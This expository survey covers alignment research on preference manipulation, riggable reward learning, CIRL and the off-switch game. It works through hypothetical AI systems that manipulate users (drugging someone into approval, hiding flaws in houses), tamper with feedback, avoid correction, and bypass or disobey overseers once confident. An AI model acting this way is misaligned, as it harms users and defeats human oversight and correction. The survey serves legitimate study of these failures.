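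These numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the effects of the AI's actions. Yet many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no formula that uses only the rewards and the transition rule can give the right answer in both cases. A designer could write a separate rule for each case, but a general assistant will face many cases that nobody anticipated.

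An obvious objection is that the description leaves out facts that distinguish the two cases. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, for instance, while exercise is healthy. Perhaps Diana, on a calm evening, would endorse being nudged, and Bob would never endorse being misled. Carroll and colleagues agree that the argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could list every relevant fact and get people to express it accurately as a reward. The disagreement is therefore partly a practical one about how many of the relevant facts a model can include.

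Inaction also affects people. A social media feed has to show some posts by default, and those will influence the reader. To analyse the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues had to decide what counted as doing nothing. They chose showing ordinary news, and describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary.

The eight objectives fail in some cases even though the model assumes that the AI knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change them, so the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance of what people want. Real systems would have to learn both the reward functions and how their actions change them. However, the comparison doesn't prove that every objective must lead to unacceptable behaviour, because it consists only of counterexamples to these eight and the argument from Bob and Diana.

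Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a different reason. Teachers, therapists and friends often change people in ways that most of us find acceptable, without a theory of which self's preferences should count. Similarly, theorems show that no voting system can meet every reasonable requirement, but countries still hold useful elections. An AI might also make acceptable tradeoffs without being optimal in any definite sense. This seems right. But a good teacher relies on judgement about each student, and it is unclear how to train an AI to have that judgement without an objective that already reflects it.

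### Setting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern the influence. It describes a person's preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Its model also tracks her beliefs separately from her preferences, and separates the AI's actions from the design of the interface, which people control. The AI tries to improve her well-being over the whole period, as far as it can estimate it, within five limits:

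- Inner coherence: the layers of her preferences may not conflict with each other by more than a set amount in total.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she may not be too dissatisfied with how it went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences may not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI may not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
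- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These limits use information that Bob's and Diana's reward numbers leave out. Conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, which the fourth limit forbids, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. This supports the reply that a fuller description can separate the two cases. But this distinction works only where the harm involves a false belief, and a feed that gradually leaves someone unable to enjoy anything longer than a minute may never show her anything false.

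Some of the other limits have the weaknesses of the objectives they resemble. Reflective endorsement, like final reward, relies on the person's view at the end, and Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of how he had changed. An AI could meet the first limit by talking someone out of an ambition that conflicts with her habits. The hope is that each limit will rule out changes that the others allow, and in these cases that depends largely on bounded influence.

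The paper defines bounded influence by comparing the person's average preferences under the AI with her average preferences under the baseline. Suppose her political views are measured from −1 to 1 and would stay at 0 without the AI. An AI that is equally likely to drive her to either extreme leaves the average at 0, so it counts as having no influence. It would count as having influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares the probabilities of all the possible outcomes and not just their average.

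*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges another problem with the baseline. Comparing the AI's effects with what would happen without intervention makes sense for preventing manipulation, but some people are already heading towards addiction or violence, and for them a large change may be an improvement. For a tutoring system, the paper suggests comparing the AI with a human tutor instead. Someone must choose the baseline for each case, the size of each limit and the way to measure conflict between layers, and the paper leaves these choices open. It also doesn't test the framework on people or in simulation. It presents the limits as one possible set, and as a way to make value judgements explicit rather than avoid them.

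### Keeping up with changing social norms

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind study what happens when a society uses personal assistants while its norms are changing. Each simulated user has values V and an assistant with a model M of those values. The environment, E, represents the values that work best under current conditions. At each step, the assistant's model moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values. The user's values move towards the environment at a rate w, as she learns from experience, and towards the assistant's model at a rate α. In the full simulation, 1,000 users also influence their neighbours and change a little at random.

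The assistant learns from what the user valued in the past, so it holds her back. If the environment moves at a steady speed v and we ignore the neighbours and the random changes, the distance between the user's values and the environment settles at:

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the default settings (v = 0.002, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), she lags by 0.08. Without the assistant's influence, she would lag by 0.04. If α were 0.5, she would lag by 0.24.

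She may not notice, because the assistant's model stays within v/λ, or 0.02, of her own values, however strongly the assistant influences her. People in the model trust an assistant that shares their values, so she would go on using it more than 99% of the time while both of them fell behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The pair's score is only about 2% below the maximum at the default settings, but about 13% below it when α is 0.5.

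Sudden changes do more damage. In one simulation, the environment jumped by 1.5 after 30 steps. Users recovered quickly when α was 0.1, but when it was 0.5, they were still far from the new environment and using their assistants heavily when the run ended 120 steps after the jump. Recovery was slowest when the assistant had a strong influence and updated its model slowly. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change, and warn that societies otherwise risk value lock-in.

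The conclusion depends heavily on the model's setup. The parameter α, called "alignment strength", measures how strongly the assistant pulls its user towards her past values, so it is hardly surprising that more alignment slows people down. The assistant in the model also never tells its user anything new about the world. One that did could speed up her learning, which would raise w and shorten the lag.

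The model also treats fitting in with the environment as success. If a society's norms became crueller, users who lagged behind would score badly, even though we might admire them. Tomašev and colleagues say that they aren't making ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. So the simulations show how assistants could slow changes in values, but not whether any particular change is worth slowing.

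The model can't represent one risk of faster updating. An assistant has the lock-in problem of initial reward if it never updates its picture of the user. Constant updating creates the problem of real-time reward if the assistant also plans to maximise her approval, because it can then gain by changing what she wants. The simulated assistants don't plan, so they never try to make their users easier to satisfy, and quick updating looks better than it might be in a system that plans.

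## Whether an AI can gain by steering what it learns

An AI system that learns what a person wants can often affect the evidence it learns from. The feed that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist raised its score by changing his preferences. A system might also change what someone says about her reward function without changing the function itself. Researchers have argued since 2016 about whether CIRL gives an AI system a reason to do this.

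### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that it does. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI assumes that the person knows her reward function and that her words and actions reveal it correctly.
2. Some of the AI's actions change what she will say or do, and the AI can predict how.
3. Some of the reward functions she might report are easier to satisfy than others.
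4. The AI tries to maximise whichever reward function it ends up attributing to her.

The AI therefore gains by getting her to report a desire that is easy to satisfy. In Armstrong's usual example, an AI asks someone whether she wants heroin, and she says no. If it injects her with heroin before asking, she says yes, and that desire is easy to satisfy. Armstrong says that giving the AI several theories of human error wouldn't help, because it would have the same reason to influence which theory it adopts.

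Shah added numbers to the example in a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, another of Armstrong's posts. Suppose that if the AI injects her without asking, it will learn a reward function that gives 5 to injecting and 7 to asking. If it asks, she will say no, and it will learn one that gives −1 to injecting and 1 to asking. Asking is better under both reward functions, but the AI compares the 5 it would get by injecting with the 1 it would get by asking, so it injects her.

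Armstrong later restated the argument within the CIRL game. In the starting state, nothing earns any reward or affects what happens next, but one of the robot's possible first actions, a′, manipulates the human, for example with drugs or propaganda. If the robot takes a′, she follows the best policy for θ′ from then on. Otherwise she follows the best policy for θ, her real reward parameter. The robot can predict all this without knowing θ or θ′, and it could interpret her behaviour in three ways:

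- Part of her behaviour is a mistake. But as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone doesn't show which part.
- Her reward parameter is whichever one she acts on. The robot then chooses her reward function with its first action, and picks the one that is easier to maximise.
- She has a single reward function that follows θ if the robot leaves her alone and θ′ if it manipulates her. The robot then seems to be learning a fixed fact, but it still decides which half applies.

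Under the last two interpretations, the robot's choice depends on how it scales rewards under θ and θ′, a problem that real-time reward also has.

### Why one consistent model has nothing to gain

The alignment researchers Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano replied to Armstrong's post that a CIRL robot wouldn't behave like this. Taylor pointed out that CIRL treats the true reward function as a historical fact, which the robot can't change. Christiano added that a robot that follows Bayes' rule can't expect to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses. If it expected some action to make it more confident in a hypothesis on average, it should already be more confident in it. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence.

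In Taylor's example, a robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a woman likes heroin. Injecting her is worth 5 if she does and −5 if she doesn't, and leaving her alone is worth 0. The robot assumes that her answers are 80% accurate, whether or not it has injected her. It therefore expects her to say yes with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A yes would raise its belief to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and a no would lower it to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these beliefs average 0.4, so injecting her is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the robot leaves her alone.

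Now suppose that everyone says yes after an injection, whatever her taste. Three robots could handle this differently:

| Robot | Chance of a yes that it expects after an injection | Its belief after a yes | Value it expects from injecting her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model: knows that everyone says yes | 1 | 0.40 | −1 |
| Mistaken model: thinks answers are always 80% accurate | 0.44 | 0.73 | −1 |
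| Split model: predicts answers correctly but interprets them as 80% accurate | 1 | 0.73 | 2.3 |

Only the split robot injects her to get a yes. Taylor suggested that Armstrong had this design in mind, and said that it was inconsistent with the CIRL literature and had no advocates that Taylor knew of. Christiano couldn't construct any Bayesian agent that would manipulate people in this way. A robot learns something from her yes only if it doesn't realise that the injection caused the answer, but then it has no reason to inject her to get that answer.

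Shah made a similar point in 2020, in reply to *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, where Armstrong repeats the argument. Suppose developers build an estimator, which infers rewards by assuming people are noisily rational, and an actor, which understands the world and tries to maximise reward according to the estimator's final estimate. Shah agreed that the actor would learn to trick the estimator, but asked why anyone would combine a smart system with a dumb one. In CIRL, the same model predicts the person's behaviour and interprets it.

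But RLHF is fairly close to the split design. Like the split robot, the agent that hid error messages from its rater did well because its score depended on a judgement that it could influence and that the reward model treated as accurate.

The robot with the mistaken model can also do harm. Suppose it can learn her taste only from what she says after a first dose, and could then give her ten more. It calculates that the first dose is worth −1 on average and each later dose is worth 1, because it would stop if she said no, so it expects the experiment to be worth 9 in total. The robot injects her, she says yes, as everyone does after a first dose, and it continues. Together, the eleven doses are actually worth −11 on average. Shah accepts that a robot might do this. It would be acting on a false conclusion, without having tried to bias what it learned.

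### A reward function that explains both answers

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction and replied that the AI doesn't need two conflicting models. Suppose the AI assumes that people always answer correctly, and it knows that this person would say no to heroin before an injection and yes after one. Both answers are correct under a single reward function, in which she likes heroin if someone forces it on her and dislikes it otherwise. Similarly, if someone at gunpoint says she is perfectly happy, an AI that assumes she is rational will conclude that she likes being threatened.

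Conservation of expected evidence doesn't prevent this. Suppose the AI starts with a 60% probability that she always dislikes heroin, 39% that she always likes it, and 1% that she likes it only if someone forces it on her. Only the last possibility fits both answers, so its probability rises to 100% as soon as the AI learns what she would say. A reliable prediction is enough for the AI to learn this without injecting her. It has followed Bayes' rule without steering what it learns, but it now values forcing heroin on her at 5.

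In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong argues against excluding such conditional reward functions as too contrived, because ordinary preferences have the same form. People want food when they are hungry and don't when they are full. The post also imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after trying them a few times. Most of us wouldn't mind if an AI persuaded this person to try them, but would object if it did the same with heroin. To treat the two cases differently, the AI needs normative assumptions, which Armstrong calls bridging assumptions in this post.

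Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought that CIRL was safer than ordinary IRL because the person can tell the robot what she wants. Armstrong agreed that this helps slightly, because she could say "don't give me heroin". But a very capable AI could predict both this objection and what she would say after an injection, and would still need to know which to believe.

Shah's final position was narrower than Armstrong had first understood. An optimal policy for an assistance game won't rig its learning relative to the beliefs built into that game, but the game can still be unsafe if those beliefs are wrong. Shah agreed that inferring rewards on the assumption that people are rational would probably be unsafe. This seems right, and much of Armstrong's conclusion still holds. An AI can end up manipulating someone because it treats her as an infallible reporter when she isn't, even if it isn't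 trying to learn an easy reward function. The robot with the correct model avoids this because it treats a yes after an injection as uninformative. Developers would need to build in that kind of knowledge for every way an AI can affect what people say.

### Learning processes that an AI can't steer

As a simple fix for the heroin example, Shah suggested that the AI choose each action by its current estimate of the reward and update the estimate only afterwards. But an article on the website Arbital shows that this can make an AI avoid feedback. A robot is 60% sure that its user wants a parcel at home and 40% sure that she wants it at her office. If she sees the robot on its way, she will correct any mistake. By its current estimate, delivery to her home is worth 0.6 and delivery to her office 0.4, so being seen is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This is 0.08 less than delivering to her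 home unseen, so the robot will take a detour to avoid her if the detour lowers the reward by less than 0.08. A robot that allowed for what it would learn from her would value being seen at 1, because the parcel would always go to the right place.

Counting future learning solves this problem, but it brings back Armstrong's worry for any AI with a split model. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for such systems. They study an agent that learns what its supervisor values from a reward signal, and might tamper with the signal. For each state s that an action could lead to, the agent calculates two probabilities. B(r | s) is the chance that it will observe signal r, and C(r | s) is the chance that r is the correct signal, given its beliefs about what the supervisor values. It may take the action only if

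B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r and every such s

They prove that the agent's possible later beliefs then average out to its present belief, so the agent gains nothing by tampering. It can still learn from what it observes. In their analogy, you shouldn't conclude that there is milk in the fridge just because you decided to look, but you should once you see it.

In the heroin case, the split robot predicts with probability 1 that she will say yes, while its beliefs about her taste imply a probability of 0.44. The rule therefore forbids the injection, although nobody has told the robot that heroin is manipulative. But the designer must supply beliefs about the person's values that match the robot's predictions whenever nothing distorts the signal. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably.

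Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two more general conditions. For them, a learning process is any rule that turns the complete history h of an AI's actions and observations into a probability P(R | h) for each reward function R. The process is unriggable if the AI can't change the average reward function that it expects to end up with. In symbols, this sum must be the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far:

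Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment μ determine the probability of each reward function, so that the AI can only discover which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

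| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent affects | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The same career, with equal chances of banker and doctor | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor with equal chances, independently of each other | The career, if they disagree, but not the chance of each career | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother banker, father doctor | The career | Riggable |

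In the riggable case, the child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her reduced the reward by 1, because 9 is more than 1, although asking the father would then be better under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads to such a choice.

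An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the AI can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins, without changing which colour it will play. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the AI does better by reversing the reward, since it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

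The two conditions are partly equivalent. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after each history, so both lead to the same behaviour. However, the reward functions that the counterpart treats as correct can be odd. In the example of the parents who answer independently, if both would say banker, the child's correct reward function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

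Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a small grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. An answer of "banker" meant the agent should collect the money, and "doctor" meant it should collect the stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the agent went to ask her even though it could already predict her answer, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both would say doctor, the agent avoided asking, remained formally undecided and took the money. It valued this at 4.9, but the true reward was −0.1. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2 but earned 2.45 on average, because he was often wrong.

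### What these guarantees cost

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an AI to maximise the reward function that someone would have put in an envelope if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would have contained. In the heroin case, the AI would have to go by what she would have said if it had done nothing, which is no.

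In the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, and agents that used it avoided all three errors. This is partly because the researchers had already decided that her answer was the correct one. The method doesn't show which default is right. It also requires the AI to estimate how a conversation that never took place would have gone.

Another drawback is that developers have to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the AI is running. To make "ask a parent" uninfluenceable, developers may have to define exactly what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

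Plausible rules can also be riggable. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies, and it accepts the honest guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard is honest. If it is 98% sure, expects that guard to say "cake", and can provide death more easily than cake, it does better by asking no more questions or by forcing the guard to say "death".

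An uninfluenceable learning process can still lead to manipulation if it learns the wrong thing. A reader of that post imagined an AI whose reward function measures how much its teacher smiles. Nothing the AI does changes the reward function, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the AI has a strong reason to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The same problem arises with the person who supposedly likes heroin only when someone forces it on her. If the AI treats this as a fixed fact about her, its learning process is uninfluenceable, but it still injects her.

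### Cases from the MIRI colloquium

Participants in a colloquium at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for cases in which CIRL goes wrong even with a correct model of the world and a prior that includes the best reward function. They accepted that a robot could still learn the right reward from someone who was noisily rational or slightly biased. But they found three cases with more serious errors, all caused by the robot treating the person's choices as optimal even when its model of the world implies that they aren't.

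In one case, a person has circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she sees all three, she chooses C half the time, B a third of the time and A a sixth of the time. The robot knows that A is worth 0 and that one of B and C is worth 10 and the other 5. Showing her all three carries a penalty of 1, so the robot shows her only B and C. She picks B, and the robot becomes confident that B is best. Showing her all three would have given it reason to doubt this.

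In another case, someone wants to solve a puzzle but can't without a hint. The robot assumes that she plays optimally, so when she gives up, it concludes that she didn't want to solve it. If the robot incurs any penalty for giving a hint, it never gives her one.

In the most worrying case, an AI builds houses, and a buyer approves each one or has it torn down. If the AI builds openly, 80% of its houses are flawless. It can instead hide any flaws, so that every house looks perfect. A demolished house is worth 0, and an approved house built openly is worth 10. An approved house built deceptively is worth −100 if the buyer minds manipulation and 11 if she likes it.

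Suppose the AI has ten houses to build and thinks the buyer is equally likely to like manipulation or to mind it. Building all ten openly is worth 80. If the AI assumes that buyers always choose optimally, it expects a buyer who minds manipulation to reject a deceptive house. It can therefore build one deceptive house as a test and then use whichever method she prefers, a plan it values at 91. But a real buyer who can't see the flaws approves the house. The AI concludes that she likes manipulation and deceives her nine more times, for a true loss of 1,000.

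Later work has partly answered these cases. According to a commenter called orthonormal, CIRL's creators knew about the difficulty in 2016, and Hadfield-Menell was planning to have robots infer a person's reward and her psychology together. In *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (2017), a follow-up to discussions at MIRI, orthonormal suggested testing methods on simple models of irrational people. The assistive bandit from Chan and colleagues comes closest to answering the puzzle case, since its robot offers people options they wouldn't have asked for. But it models people who don't know what they like, while the puzzle-solver knows what she wants and lacks the ability to get it.

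Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever hide information from her. They say that an action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effects and the same immediate reward but would tell her more. They find three reasons for an optimal assistant to interfere:

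- It may know something that she doesn't, and hiding one thing can be a way of signalling another. This can happen even when she plays optimally, but there is always an equally good pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.
- If she simply takes the best immediate option, hiding information can work as a question about her preferences. This reason disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she wants.
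- If she is noisily rational, she may make fewer mistakes when she knows less.

To illustrate the last reason, suppose β is 1 and one train is always better than the other, by 2.5 on half of all days and by 7.5 on the rest. If she knows which kind of day it is, she takes the worse train on 7.6% of the days when the difference is small, and almost never on the others. If she knows only that the average difference is 5, she takes the worse train on 0.7% of all days. Hiding the information raises her average gain from choosing between the trains from 4.90 to 4.97.

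Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though she is less certain. For example, a perfect-looking house would not reassure a buyer who knew that the AI hid flaws. The buyer in the colloquium's example doesn't know that the AI hides them, so the AI can't learn from her approval whether she minds.

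## When an AI should defer to a person who makes mistakes

The house buyer in the MIRI example can protect herself only if the AI accepts her decision when she rejects a house. An AI that serves her reward function has a reason to accept her decision if the decision gives it new information. The strength of that reason depends on how sure the AI already is and how often she is wrong.

### The off-switch game

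Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this with a very small CIRL game. A robot is considering one action, which is worth U_a to a human. She knows U_a, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

- act at once and bypass her, which yields U_a;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. She then either allows it, for U_a, or switches the robot off, for 0.

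Let π(U_a) be the probability that she allows an action worth U_a. The value of deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0)

where both expectations use the robot's belief about U_a. If she is rational, she allows the action when U_a is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U_a could be positive or negative, because she removes the harmful cases and keeps the rest.

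*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that every value from −40 to 60 is equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

Rob asks Alice because her answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her, not because anyone has told it to obey. If Rob thought Alice pressed the switch at random, waiting for her would only give it a weighted average of U_a and 0, which can't be higher than the larger of the two.

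A corollary is that a robot certain of U_a defers only to a perfectly rational person, and even then it is indifferent between deferring and doing what she would have chosen. Suppose the robot is sure that an action is worth 5 and thinks there is a 2% chance that the person will stop it by mistake. Deferring then loses 0.1 on average and gains nothing. Refusing to defer makes sense in one of the paper's examples, where a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch, but it makes less sense if the system is certain and wrong.

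### How many mistakes are too many

An example with two outcomes shows how quickly the AI's incentive to defer disappears. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability p, which is at least one half, and −1 otherwise. The person misjudges the action with probability e, whether it is worth +1 or −1.

Acting yields p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the robot defers, she allows a good action with probability p(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)e, so deferring yields

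p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence, p | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1% |

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the off-switch game to the same two quantities, the robot's confidence in the action and the chance that the human acts rationally. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a more general version, in which the size of the gains and losses can vary and the person may be better at spotting good actions than bad ones. Deferring beats acting if

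P(bad) × P(she stops a bad action) × average loss > P(good) × P(she stops a good action) × average gain

The robot therefore has more reason to defer when a bad action would do more harm. If p is 0.9 and a bad action does 5 units of harm instead of 1, the robot does better by deferring as long as the person errs less than 36% of the time.

The type of mistake also affects whether an AI should defer. With p = 0.9 and equal stakes again, acting without deferring yields 0.80. Deferring to someone who allows every good action but misses half of the bad ones yields 0.85, while deferring to someone who stops every bad action but also 15% of the good ones yields only 0.765. So a confident system has more reason to bypass a cautious supervisor than one who approves too much.

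Rob may tolerate even fewer mistakes. In another version of the hotel example, he thinks every value from −10 to 90 is equally likely, so he is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. This limit is much stricter than 10% because a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5.

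Noisy rationality is a more reassuring assumption, because it implies that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. At β = 1, a person misjudges an action worth 1 or −1 about 27% of the time, but misjudges one worth 10 or −10 only about once in 22,000 decisions. A robot with p = 0.9 would bypass her when the stakes are 1 and defer to her when they are 10.

For a noisily rational person and a robot whose belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

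Δ = σ² × E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

Here π′ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is the benefit of her decision responding to value. The second is the loss her interference would cause if it were unrelated to value. As the robot becomes more certain of U_a, σ² shrinks, and so does the first term.

### Confidence that isn't earned

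The p in these calculations is the robot's own belief, which may be wrong. Suppose that only 60% of its proposed actions are good, but it thinks 99% are. If the person errs 5% of the time, the robot calculates that acting is worth 0.98 and deferring 0.94, so it acts without consulting her. In reality, acting is worth 0.20 and deferring 0.55. A well-calibrated robot with the same p would make the same choice, correctly. The incentive to defer therefore weakens as the robot's confidence grows, whether or not that confidence is justified.

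Too much uncertainty about what people want makes a robot less useful, so designers can't solve this by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it created, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

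Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, examine where the robot's belief comes from. In their version, the human first sends the robot a message comparing options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot learns her taste from this message using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that yields a range of plausible utility functions instead of a single one. It then makes a new recipe, keeps the usual one, or lets her choose. She is boundedly rational, meaning that random noise affects her judgement, so she confuses recipes she likes about equally.

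Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will defer to a person who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain about her utility. Even an uncertain robot may not defer, because her errors may outweigh what it would learn from her. In 1,000 simulations, robots learned from 30 noisy comparisons each. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred, while three that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues compare the first robot to an ordinary neural network with no measure of uncertainty. If communication has any cost, a robot that is certain of her utility never asks, even if she is perfectly rational, because it would learn nothing from her answer.

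Sometimes a person can't rank two options. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who accepts either of two recipes when the difference between them is too small for her to taste. If a robot defers to her then, the result is a pair of possible payoffs, with a small penalty for her indecision. A robot that already knows the value of each recipe does better by choosing for her. If the robot is uncertain of the values, whether it should defer can depend on whether it judges the pair by the worse or the better payoff.

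Options can also be incomparable because a person has several aims, such as taste and health, and each recipe is better on one of them. The main results carry over in a weaker form. They establish when some other option beats deferring by every standard, and when none does. In the remaining cases, the robot has no best choice. Benavoli and colleagues expect the robot to defer more often, because several utilities are harder to learn than one, but they don't prove this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies the same type of game to a robot that can block or cause its own shutdown. One of the paper's requirements is that people's preferences about the task and about the shutdown don't depend on each other.

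### When the AI knows things that she doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person can make a bad decision if she lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI that helps someone delete files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

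| Her operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and she agrees only on version 2.0. This earns 1.75 on average, more than any other plan.

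The best plan can have the AI act without deferring to a person, even if she never makes an irrational choice. Garber and colleagues prove that if she knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without losing anything. If the AI knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving her more information or letting the AI send her a few more messages can make the AI defer less.

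If the AI can tell her everything it has observed, there is again a best plan in which it always defers. In the file example, telling her the type of code raises the average to 2. This is practical for one fact about a program, but harder for an AI whose decision is based on millions of observations. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a related problem, in which only the human knows her reward and only the AI knows how good its proposals are.

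### Obedience and its price

In the off-switch game, a person only decides whether to allow one action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), she gives an order in every round. The robot can follow the order, or it can estimate θ from all her orders so far and take the action that is best under that estimate.

Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea but orders the wrong one 20% of the time. A robot that always obeys her brings the right drink 80% of the time, while a robot that has seen nine orders and brings whichever drink she has ordered most is right with probability 98%. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate of what the person wants as by obeying, and that the best robot is completely obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational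 the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain over obeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

The robot can achieve this gain only by disobeying some orders, since a robot that follows every order can't do better than the orders. As its estimate improves, it obeys only correct orders. In this example, it would refuse the person's orders about one day in five, always when she had made a mistake.

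This gain can become a loss if the robot has the wrong model of what the person cares about. Suppose a robot models a traveller as caring only about a weighted sum of price and duration. It finds three flights, one of which is exactly halfway between the others on both. No weights can make the middle flight the single best choice, so if she orders it because it has the most legroom, the robot will book a different one. In simulations, robots missing such features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed too much at first but still learned the right θ in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

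They also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features, using the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders most probable. If the size of θ is limited, a robot that has seen a single order from a noisily rational person will follow it if any candidate θ makes that order best. The robot therefore starts with a trial period in which it always obeys. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably can't represent what the person wants, so it keeps obeying permanently. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

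As with the noisily rational model, a wrong noise level doesn't change what this robot does. It can change the actions of a robot that averages over its full belief, although that robot does better than this one if its model is right.

### Errors that her instructions can't correct

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch is meant for when the designers have made a mistake, but the theorems assume that the AI's prior and family of reward functions are correct.

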